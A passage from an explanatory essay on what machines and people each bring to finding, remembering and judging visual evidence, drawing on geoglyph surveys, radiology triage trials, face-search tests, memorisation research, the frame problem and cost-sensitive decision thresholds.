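Archaeologists have used the same approach to find figures on the ground. The Nazca people of southern Peru made large figures, called geoglyphs, by clearing or piling up stones on the desert surface. Until the early 2000s researchers found 1.5 of them a year, according to Archaeology's *Nazca Ghost Glyphs* (2025), and high-resolution aerial photographs raised the rate to 18.7 a year between 2004 and 2020. Finding 430 took nearly a century. Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*, then ran a machine-learning system over images of the whole region and confirmed 303 more in six months of fieldwork.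 At the 2004–2020 rate, that would have taken 16 years.

The six months do not include the time spent building the system or reviewing its suggestions, and archaeologists reviewed about 36 suggestions for each one they thought promising. heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs* describes how they then went into the desert to confirm the figures, with drone photographs as evidence. Even so, easier targets are unlikely to explain the gain, because the system was good at finding the smaller relief figures, which are much harder to make out than the famous giant line drawings.

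### Checking what the machine flags

In both searches people had to look at whatever the machine picked out, and this work grows with the size of the archive. A person who looked at each of 100 million images for one second would need about 27,800 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. If a machine scans them all and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the ordinary ones, it still leaves about 100,000 images to check. At ten seconds each, a person would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

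If the machine takes 60 hours to score the images, as AnomalyMatch did, and the person then works for 278 hours, the whole job lasts 338 hours. A machine ten times as fast would save 54 hours, and an infinitely fast one would save 60. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs that run on many processors. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part used to take. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* gives the formula for a task shared between a person and a computer. If the computer's part takes time *C* and the person's part takes time *P*, a faster computer can make the whole job at most 1 + *C*/*P* times as fast, which here is 1 + 60/278, or about 1.2. Halving the false alarms would save 139 hours, more than twice as much as an infinitely fast machine would.

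Once a machine is fast, its makers gain more by improving its specificity than by making it faster. They could also raise the detection threshold, but the machine would then miss some real targets.

The checker's mistakes may be a bigger problem than the hours, because people are bad at checking long lists made up mostly of false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million images show something new and the machine flags 900 of them. Fewer than 1% of the images on the checker's list are then real finds, and when targets were that rare, Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of them. If the checker did the same, 630 of the original 1,000 would be found. O'Ryan avoided this problem by reading only the top of a ranked list, where nearly everything was unusual. He risked the opposite error, because people who keep finding targets become more likely to see one in a doubtful picture, and he classified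 the objects without a second judge.

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Hospitals also use fast software to help decide which scan a radiologist should read first. Among American outpatients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, the time from scan to interpretation rose 27% between 2023 and 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). Triage software examines each scan as it arrives and, if it detects possible signs of an urgent problem, moves the scan to the front of the queue or alerts the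 radiologist. This software changes only the order of reading, whereas in some breast screening trials software takes over part of the reading itself.

Many of the studies concern pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that kills about 30% of untreated patients. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from before and after a Chicago hospital installed AI triage software. During working hours, the average wait for a report on a patient with a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

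The savings depend on the queue, because moving a scan ahead saves only the time it would have spent waiting behind other scans. A new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the queue was longer in working hours. Thompson and colleagues put these arrival rates, along with reading times and the software's error rates, into a simulation, which predicted savings of about 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes outside them. The simulation's agreement with the observed savings makes this explanation more believable than a before-and-after comparison at one hospital would on its own. However, the records were poor, and the team had to drop almost a third of the examinations because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan.

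Results elsewhere are less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports on a Yale study of 484 emergency patients with serious lung clots, treated before or after the hospital began sending pop-up alerts to radiologists. Report times stayed at just over an hour, and neither the time to treatment nor the length of stay changed significantly. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of nearly 10,000 head CT scans, in which reports on patients with bleeding in the brain took 147.1 minutes without the AI triage software and 149.9 with it.

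Part of the disagreement comes from what the software does after flagging a scan. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the queue cut reporting time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%. This would fit the Yale result. But reordering doesn't give radiologists more time, so moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. New studies continue to report conflicting results. RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Friday Article Index* (2026), from the December meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, lists one in which triage software cut waits for lung-clot scans and another in which it had mixed success in busy settings.

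An earlier report helps patients only if somebody can act on it. When a blocked large artery causes a stroke, a team stands ready to remove the clot, and minutes matter. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* links detection software to notifying the team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure 23 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival. Nearly all of the time saved in notifying the team seems to have carried over to treatment.

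In one trial, faster reporting of chest X-rays did little to speed up the diagnosis of suspected lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*) ran the randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, using 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. Software read every X-ray on arrival and, on randomly chosen days, also moved suspicious ones forward for immediate reporting. The median wait for a report was 34 hours on those days and 47 hours on the others. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance.

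Amdahl's law explains most of this. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so patients could have gained little even if every later step had moved up by the same amount. The trial was designed to detect a ten-day improvement and was too small to detect a gain of half a day. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". He blamed the later steps of telling the patient, booking the CT scan, finding a clinic slot and convening the specialists. English guidance asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and the hospitals managed only 477 scans that quickly during the trial.

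In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, a hospital changed those steps too. Radiographers trained to report X-rays read them at once and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial was much smaller, with 49 cancers. Software can do the radiographers' part where same-day appointments are available. MedImaging International's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* (2026) describes a scheme in which a program picks out high-risk women from their screening mammograms, and the clinic gives them further imaging and, if needed, a biopsy on the same day, instead of after a wait that can last weeks.

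## Do learned systems have perfect recall?

A learned system has exact recall only if engineers connect it to a stored collection, such as a hospital archive. The archive returns last year's chest X-ray exactly as the scanner recorded it, but a network trained on every X-ray in the archive cannot reproduce it that way. Each image changed the network's weights slightly during training, so only a faint trace of it remains, mixed with the traces of all the others.

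### What people remember

People remember pictures far better than most of them would guess. For *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), the psychologist Lionel Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. He then showed them 160 pairs, each with one photograph they had seen and one they had not, and asked which looked more familiar. They chose correctly 83% of the time. Guessing alone would give 50%, so Standing corrected for luck. If 17% of the answers were wrong guesses, about another 17% were probably lucky ones, which leaves 66% remembered, or about 6,600 photographs. A group that saw 1,000 remembered about 770. The share remembered fell slowly as the collection grew, and Standing found no limit on how many pictures people could remember.

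The students may have remembered much less than the full photographs. As *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out, the old and new pictures in such tests looked quite different, so a short mental description ("dog on a beach") might have been enough. Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and colleagues tested whether people remember more than that in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). Fourteen people looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. Then, shown pairs of objects, they picked the one they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 88% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as open instead of closed. A short description would seldom have been enough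 to choose correctly in the last two tests.

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, asked 25 students to spend an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people. The students were still adding names when the time ran out, so the researchers extended the trend and estimated that each could eventually have listed about 940. The students also looked at two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, and a face counted as known only if they recognised both. They recognised 4.62 famous faces for every one they had listed. Multiplying 940 by that ratio gives a little over 4,000 faces, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000 because the method is rough. Individuals ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a survey of people with lifelong face blindness, the median estimate was seven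 faces.

### Searching millions of faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of face search programs. These programs use a network to turn each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. The gallery is the stored collection of templates, each with a name or other details attached. Given a new photograph, the program compares its template with every template in the gallery and reports those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Among searches for people who are in the gallery, the miss rate is the share that fail to return them.

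In the largest of these tests, the gallery holds 12 million people, about 2,400 times as many as an average person knows. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, NIST compares programs at the threshold where three in every thousand searches for people not in the gallery raise a false alarm. Each search makes 12 million comparisons, so to meet that limit a program must wrongly match two strangers no more than about once in four billion comparisons.

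The best face recognition programs miss almost nobody when the photographs are good. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in early 2023 the French company Idemia missed the right person in only 0.12% of police mugshot searches against a gallery of 12 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August, without giving a miss rate, that it had again come first on that gallery and had cut its errors on a separate border test by more than 40% since 2025. Other companies are close behind, and *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes them as competing on scale and on side-view photographs.

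Exact storage suits this task because the answer to each search is one of the records. A program cannot identify a man by learning about the other 11,999,999 people, so the gallery must include his photograph. One photograph is enough, and the network needs no further training when he is added. When a radiologist looks for a tumour in a new patient, no stored scan is the answer, so the archive can help only by showing what tumours in general look like.

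Even in face search, most of the errors come from the network that makes the templates. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the remaining misses came largely from ageing, injury and poor photographs, and for at least 5% of images a person had to judge whether the proposed match was right. False alarms also vary between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a program that raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held only 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the extra chances for a false match account for little of the gap. Most of it must come from how poorly the network tells East Asian women apart, since the database stored everyone's template equally well.

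### What training leaves in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store about its training examples. They counted a text as memorised to the extent that the network could be used to compress it into fewer bits than general knowledge of the language would allow. They first trained small language models on random strings, which contain no general patterns, so any compression had to come from memorising. As the number of strings grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. With real text, the models memorised individual examples until they were full, then increasingly learned patterns that also worked on new text.

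This capacity is tiny compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. If their figure holds for a model of that size, its weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of the training data.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a version of the same method to another family of networks and got about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per weight in a small trainable add-on to an existing language model.

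These measurements all concern language models or networks of the same general type, but they suggest what to expect of image networks. A common design has 86 million weights, and the standard training collection, ImageNet, has 1.28 million photographs. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could store about 30 bytes per photograph, enough for a 30-letter caption, while the photograph itself takes up about 100,000 bytes.

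Thirty bytes is more than enough to store the right answer for a picture, since a choice among ten labels takes only 3.3 bits. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small pictures and trained a network on them. The network learned every label, although there was no pattern to find. All 50,000 labels take about 21 kilobytes to store, and the network had 1.6 million weights. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training pictures while retaining very little of what is in them.

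Some image networks do memorise a few of their training pictures almost exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from captions. They picked the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates, which the network was most likely to have memorised, and generated 500 images from the caption of each. They recovered near-copies of 109 pictures, or about three in 10,000.

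### Why rare examples have to be memorised

Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorising, which engineers have usually treated as a fault, is necessary for some data. His argument depends on the data having a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and very many are rare.

Suppose a network learns from 100,000 photographs of skin, and 5,000 of them are each the only example of their kind. The network cannot check whether any one of these is a labelling mistake. If the photograph is genuine, its kind probably makes up around one in 100,000 future cases. Ignoring one such photograph would make almost no difference, but ignoring all 5,000 would mean failing on roughly 5% of future patients. Memorising a mistaken label does little harm, because it affects only new pictures that closely resemble the mislabelled one.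 So the network does best by memorising all 5,000.

The argument fails if the tail is mostly mistakes, or kinds too rare to turn up again. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on real image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of networks, each on a different random part of a collection, and compared how often networks got a picture right with and without having trained on it. If networks get a picture right 90% of the time after training on it but only 20% of the time otherwise, they have mostly memorised it. When the researchers removed the memorised pictures from training, accuracy on new pictures fell. They also found cases where training on one unusual picture enabled networks to recognise a very similar one in the test.

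### Adding a store to a network

If rare examples matter so much, engineers could keep them in a database instead of storing them in the weights. Robert Geirhos, Priyank Jaini and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024). Their network only turns each picture into a list of numbers, as in face search. The system stores the lists for the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with their labels. To classify a new picture, it finds the stored pictures with the most similar lists and takes a vote among their labels.

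The main gain is flexibility. The researchers added 64 new classes by putting labelled pictures of them into the store. The system recognised these classes without further training and remained about as good at the old ones. An ordinary classifier would need retraining, which can make it lose some of its earlier abilities. Removing a mislabelled picture only requires deleting its entry, whereas removing its influence from a network's weights is hard.

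The store also makes answers traceable. A doctor who doubts the system's diagnosis could look at the earlier cases that produced it, and might notice that half of them came from one hospital or that one has the wrong label. She would still not know why the network matched those cases to hers, because the match depends on the network's weights.

One system stored more than a million ImageNet examples exactly and labelled each new picture by a vote among the most similar ones. It was right 83.5% of the time. A conventional classifier, which keeps only a compressed summary of the examples, was right 86.3% of the time when trained on the same lists of numbers representing the pictures, so exact recall did not by itself give better accuracy.

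### How many cases are enough

Some medical programs learn from no more cases than a doctor could see in a career, though people who attribute machines' success to memory often assume they learn from far more. The English breast screening programme expects its readers to interpret at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, or at least 150,000 over a 30-year career. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that matched 21 dermatologists on photographs of skin after learning from 129,450 pictures. A dermatologist could see that many patients in a career. The network had first trained on 1.28 million everyday photographs, but a dermatologist has also spent decades looking at the world before she sees her first patient.

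Beyond a certain point, more training examples of the same kind improve performance very little. Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues, in *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs* (2019), trained networks to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84 with 2,000 training images, 0.95 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 200,000, and the last increase could be due to chance. The remaining errors may come from X-rays that do not show the disease clearly or from doctors' labelling mistakes, and more images with the same faults would not correct either problem.

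A machine's larger store of examples should help most with rare diseases. A radiologist who reads 150,000 scans will see a condition that affects one patient in 50,000 about three times, perhaps years apart, while a collection of two million scans would contain about 40 cases. This advantage would hardly change an overall accuracy score.

### Recalling the right case

In 1951 Fitts and his colleagues credited people with the ability to store a great deal and to "recall relevant facts at the appropriate time". Recalling what is relevant is easy in face search, because a relevant item is by definition another picture of the same person. Most expert work has no such rule for deciding what is relevant.

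Networks can hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to name celebrities' parents, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. People have a similar weakness. Jenkins's students recognised more than four times as many famous faces as they could list from memory.

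Searching a store has a similar problem, because the nearest pictures are not always the most useful. Geirhos and colleagues had Google's multimodal model Gemini look at the pictures the search had returned and reorder them before the vote. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.5%, which is higher than the conventional classifier's. The store was the same, so the whole gain came from choosing better among the pictures already retrieved.

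In a hospital, the useful record may not look like the new one. A radiologist who sees a small shadow on a lung will usually ask for the patient's old X-rays, because a shadow that hasn't changed in five years is probably a harmless scar. The archive holds the old X-ray in perfect condition, but a program that takes in only today's picture never uses it, and a search for similar pictures would return X-rays of other patients with similar shadows.

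## What is judgement of significance, and why might training not supply it?

Judgement of significance means deciding what matters and how much. It takes three abilities, and one patient can call for all of them. Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray to check a patient with a cough for pneumonia. The radiologist ignores the marks of an old operation, which have no bearing on the cough. She sees a faint shadow that is probably harmless but asks for a CT scan anyway, because missing a cancer would be far worse than doing a needless scan. She also notices three broken ribs at different stages of healing. Nobody asked about ribs, but these may mean that someone is beating the patient.

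The radiologist has seen what is relevant, weighed how serious a mistake would be and recognised that something unexpected matters. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. A junior doctor might spot the ribs but not know how suspicious a shadow must be to justify a scan.

Statistical significance, unlike the judgement of what matters, concerns how often chance alone would produce a result like the one observed. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, gives the example of an investigator comparing the average IQ of boys and girls. The test estimates how often the investigator would find a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. A result can pass such a test and matter to nobody. Suppose colds last a week on average, give or take three days, and a drug shortens them by an hour. In a trial with 100,000 people on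 the drug and 100,000 on a dummy pill, chance would produce a difference at least that large only about twice in 1,000 trials. The result is statistically significant, but hardly anyone would take a pill to gain an hour.

### Which facts are relevant

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that computers could not pick out what is relevant. In the 1960s and 1970s Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million stored facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalled thinking that storing the facts was easy and that the real problem was "knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation".

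*Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of teaching notes on Dreyfus's work, gives the example of predicting how a jockey will do in a race. His past results matter, and the goldenrod growing beside the track does not, unless he is allergic to it. A programmer could write a rule for that exception, but the rule would need its own exceptions, such as when the jockey has taken his allergy tablets, and each of those would need more. According to the notes, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to write down rules of relevance and failed after more than 1,000.

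Minsky proposed giving the computer descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus replied that the computer would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. For that it would need another description, then another to recognise when that one applied, and so on. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the problem of explaining how a non-magical system can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context.

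Not everyone accepted that the problem was fatal. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that failing to imagine a method does not show that none exists. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, points out that logicians have solved the formal version of the frame problem, and argues that Dreyfus drew his conclusions too hastily. Papert's objection has held up well for perception, as face recognition shows.

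Learned systems also escape the regress, because their engineers do not write rules of relevance. Hubert Dreyfus recognised this and had a separate argument about them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, discusses networks that learn from examples. A good network should give new inputs the same answer as earlier inputs of the same type, and the brothers asked what counts as the same type. They compared this to intelligence test puzzles that ask for the next number in a sequence. After 2, 4, 8, most people write 16, because each number doubles. But 14 is also correct if the differences are 2, 4 and 6. A network that produced 14 would have generalised using a different rule that fits the examples equally well.

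Engineers can build a network that is limited to certain rules. But the brothers argued that the engineers have then supplied the judgement themselves, and that it will work only in the context they had in mind. To generalise as people do in any context, a network might have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that can be injured.

That last step goes further than the argument supports. Examples do leave the choice of rule open, but something other than a body might settle it. The network VGGT matches people at judging solid shapes after learning from many views of the same scenes. A multimodal model learns from an enormous amount of writing in which people have already connected pollen with allergies and allergies with poor performance, so nobody needs to give it a rule about goldenrod. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that when two rules fit the training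 examples equally well, a network may learn the one its makers did not intend, and a good score on similar examples will not reveal the mistake.

### A true pattern with the wrong meaning

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in which researchers from several American institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The programs learned from past patients to predict each new patient's probability of dying. On one set of records, neural networks reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

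The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than those without asthma. If doctors had used the rule to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have been in much greater danger.

More training would not have corrected this. Suppose 5% of the patients with asthma died in intensive care, and 25% would have died at home. The records contain only the 5%. Under the logarithmic penalty, the average penalty is 0.20 if the program gives each of these patients a score of 0.05, and 0.34 if it gives them 0.25. Training therefore moves the score toward 0.05, but the doctors need 0.25.

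The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They still rejected the networks and used logistic regression, because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially vigorous treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more readable model. It has a separate curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, showing how that feature raises or lowers the risk. The model adds these curves together with a few terms for pairs of features. On the records of 14,199 patients, it scored 0.858 against 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves showed that it had also learned the asthma pattern, and that it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too.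 The absence of a certain blood test also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look well. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana and his colleagues believe the networks of the 1990s had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as lowering the risk, and that nobody knew at the time.

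One reply to the claim that machines lack this kind of judgement is that doctors can correct such a model by hand, for example by redrawing the asthma curve so that it raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that gives patients with asthma an average risk, and describes this as conservative, since the true risk may well be higher. Because so few of these patients went without intensive care, doctors cannot tell from the records how much higher it is, and the new number has to come from medical knowledge.

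A stronger reply, made by Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, is that the program correctly estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely they were to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two likelihoods would be similar for low-risk patients, which later critics overlooked. Lasko and colleagues add that human experts also rely on clues about the process of care. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and there is no reason for a program to ignore such information if it can infer it from its data.

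Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the same model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they will actually get. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatment.

Critics do not fully agree on which risk the model should have predicted. Lasko and colleagues say it was the risk without hospital care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) says it was the risk if every patient received care of the same quality. A woman with asthma could face one risk at home and another on an ordinary ward, and the records give neither. Somebody has to decide before training which risk matters for the decision at hand, or the model will learn whichever one the records happen to contain. In this case people chose badly at first, but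 they caught the mistake because doctors knew that asthma makes it harder to breathe and found the rule absurd.

### How bad is a miss?

Even if a program estimates the right probability for the right question, the doctor still has to decide whether to act on it, and that decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. These need not be sums of money, and can stand for pain or lost time. Flagging the patient is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Clearing her is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, and rearranging that condition gives the threshold:

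*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The table applies these thresholds to 1,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of being ill, so about 50 are ill and 950 are healthy. One unit of harm is the harm of one false alarm.

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Cost of flagging all 1,000 | Cost of clearing all 1,000 | Better choice |
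|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 950 | 50 | Clear |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 950 | 450 | Clear |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 950 | 4,950 | Flag |

Two hospitals could use the same program and agree on every probability, yet treat these patients in opposite ways and both be right by their own values.

The training data do not contain the ratio, because each label is a 1 or a 0 and does not record how much harm a wrong answer would do. The usual penalty treats the two kinds of mistake alike. Giving a sick patient a score of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.30, and so does giving a healthy patient 0.9. Elkan notes that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this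 default is "most likely not optimal".

The penalty is also an average over cases, so a very rare condition hardly affects it, even if it is deadly. If one scan in 10,000 shows a condition that will kill the patient within hours, that scan gets 1/10,000 of the weight in the average, the same as a scan showing a harmless cyst.

The ratio can also vary from one case to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a genuine one earns 2% of it, refusing a genuine one costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above 4%. Similarly, a slow-growing tumour matters much more in a patient of 45 than in one of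 92, who will probably die of something else first.

Of the three abilities, this is the easiest to give to a machine. Somebody states the ratio, and the computer applies it in the same way to every patient. This works only if the program's scores are true probabilities, and many training sets include far more disease than a real population, which can make the scores too high. Suppose half the scans in the training set showed disease, and the program gives a woman a score of 0.9. In a screening programme where 80 people in 10,000 have the disease, that score corresponds to a probability of only about 7%. With a threshold of 10%, she should be cleared, but a clinic that treated the score as a probability would flag her. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which requires knowing how common the disease is in both the training set and the screened population.

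Another option is to learn the costs from data. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on estimating both costs and probabilities when neither is known. A program could also infer the ratio of these costs from experts' decisions. If a radiologist calls women back whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 3%, she is acting as though a miss were about 32 times (97/3) as bad as a false alarm.

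Choices alone don't reveal a radiologist's values, though. If she clears a faint shadow, she may think that missing a small tumour would do little harm, or she may be almost certain that the shadow is not a tumour. A program therefore needs her estimate of the probability before it can work out her values. A program trained on her choices would also copy any habit that she would disown if asked, such as clearing more doubtful cases late on a Friday. And her values may not be the patient's, since patients differ in how much they dread cancer or needless biopsies. A program, like a doctor, can find this out by asking them, but not from their scans.

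### What nobody asked about

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a formula uses facts such as a professor's age, subject and personality to give a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learned that he had just broken his leg would abandon the formula's prediction.

The formula for predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema fails when he breaks his leg because it has no variable for broken legs. The programmer could add one, but the next exception might be a flood, a funeral or a fire at the cinema. Past data would help little in deciding how much weight to give each exception, because each is so rare. A person can work out the effect of a broken leg without such data because she knows what legs are for and how people get to cinemas.

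Many medical programs have the same limitation by design. A classifier that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia has one output. It might correctly give the woman with the cough a score of 0.03, but it has no way to report her broken ribs. Engineers can instead train a program to flag whatever looks most unlike its other pictures, but what looks unusual is often unimportant, such as a necklace left on during the scan. When AnomalyMatch searched the Hubble archive, a person had to teach it which odd objects were interesting.

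A multimodal model can write about anything in the picture, including the ribs. It may still have difficulty recognising that the ribs deserve a mention when the question was about pneumonia, and only experiments can show whether it recognises this reliably.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought that the difficulty went much deeper. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on his 2019 book, he divided intelligence into two kinds. Reckoning is the calculating kind, at which computers excel, and he counted what learned systems do as reckoning. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and fits the situation at hand. He expected reckoning systems to change the world but saw nothing in AI that came close to judgment.

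He illustrated the difference in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). If he saw a cup of coffee jump two inches into the air, he would not believe his eyes. He would suspect that he had blinked, someone had knocked the desk or an earthquake had begun. He checks what he perceives against the world, in which cups do not jump. A system that only processes its input has nothing to check the input against. He also asked why we trust adults and not children to look after small children. After a disaster, a child might protest that she did everything she was told, but no list of instructions can include everything that matters.

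Suppose a scan shows two healthy kidneys, but the patient's records show that surgeons removed one in 2019. A radiologist who knows this concludes that somebody has mixed up the files, and that another patient may be about to get the wrong treatment. A program that looks for kidney tumours gives the scan a low score, which is correct for the person scanned but does not reveal the mix-up.

This part of Smith's idea describes behaviour, so engineers can try to build it. A program given the records as well as the scan could learn to compare them. But Smith also thought that a system with judgment must care about what it is thinking about and have something to lose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, written after Smith's death, she says that today's chatbots have no self with anything at stake, and that his 2019 verdict on AI still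 holds.

No test of image reading could detect caring directly, because a bored radiologist may read scans better than a devoted one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgment is "highly idealized", so it may be a suitable standard for genuine intelligence but gives less guidance than he thought on when to use AI. Hospitals that required Smith's standard would have to exclude some of the people who now read their scans.

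His view suggests a prediction that experiments could check. A system that does not care whether its picture of the world is true should do well at finding inconsistencies when asked to look for them, and worse when not asked. If a system caught mixed-up files just as often without prompting, then caring would make no difference that a patient could notice.

### Do people see real broken legs?

Experts can also miss the unexpected. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for small growths in the lungs. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists had narrowed their search to one target, much as a single-purpose classifier does.

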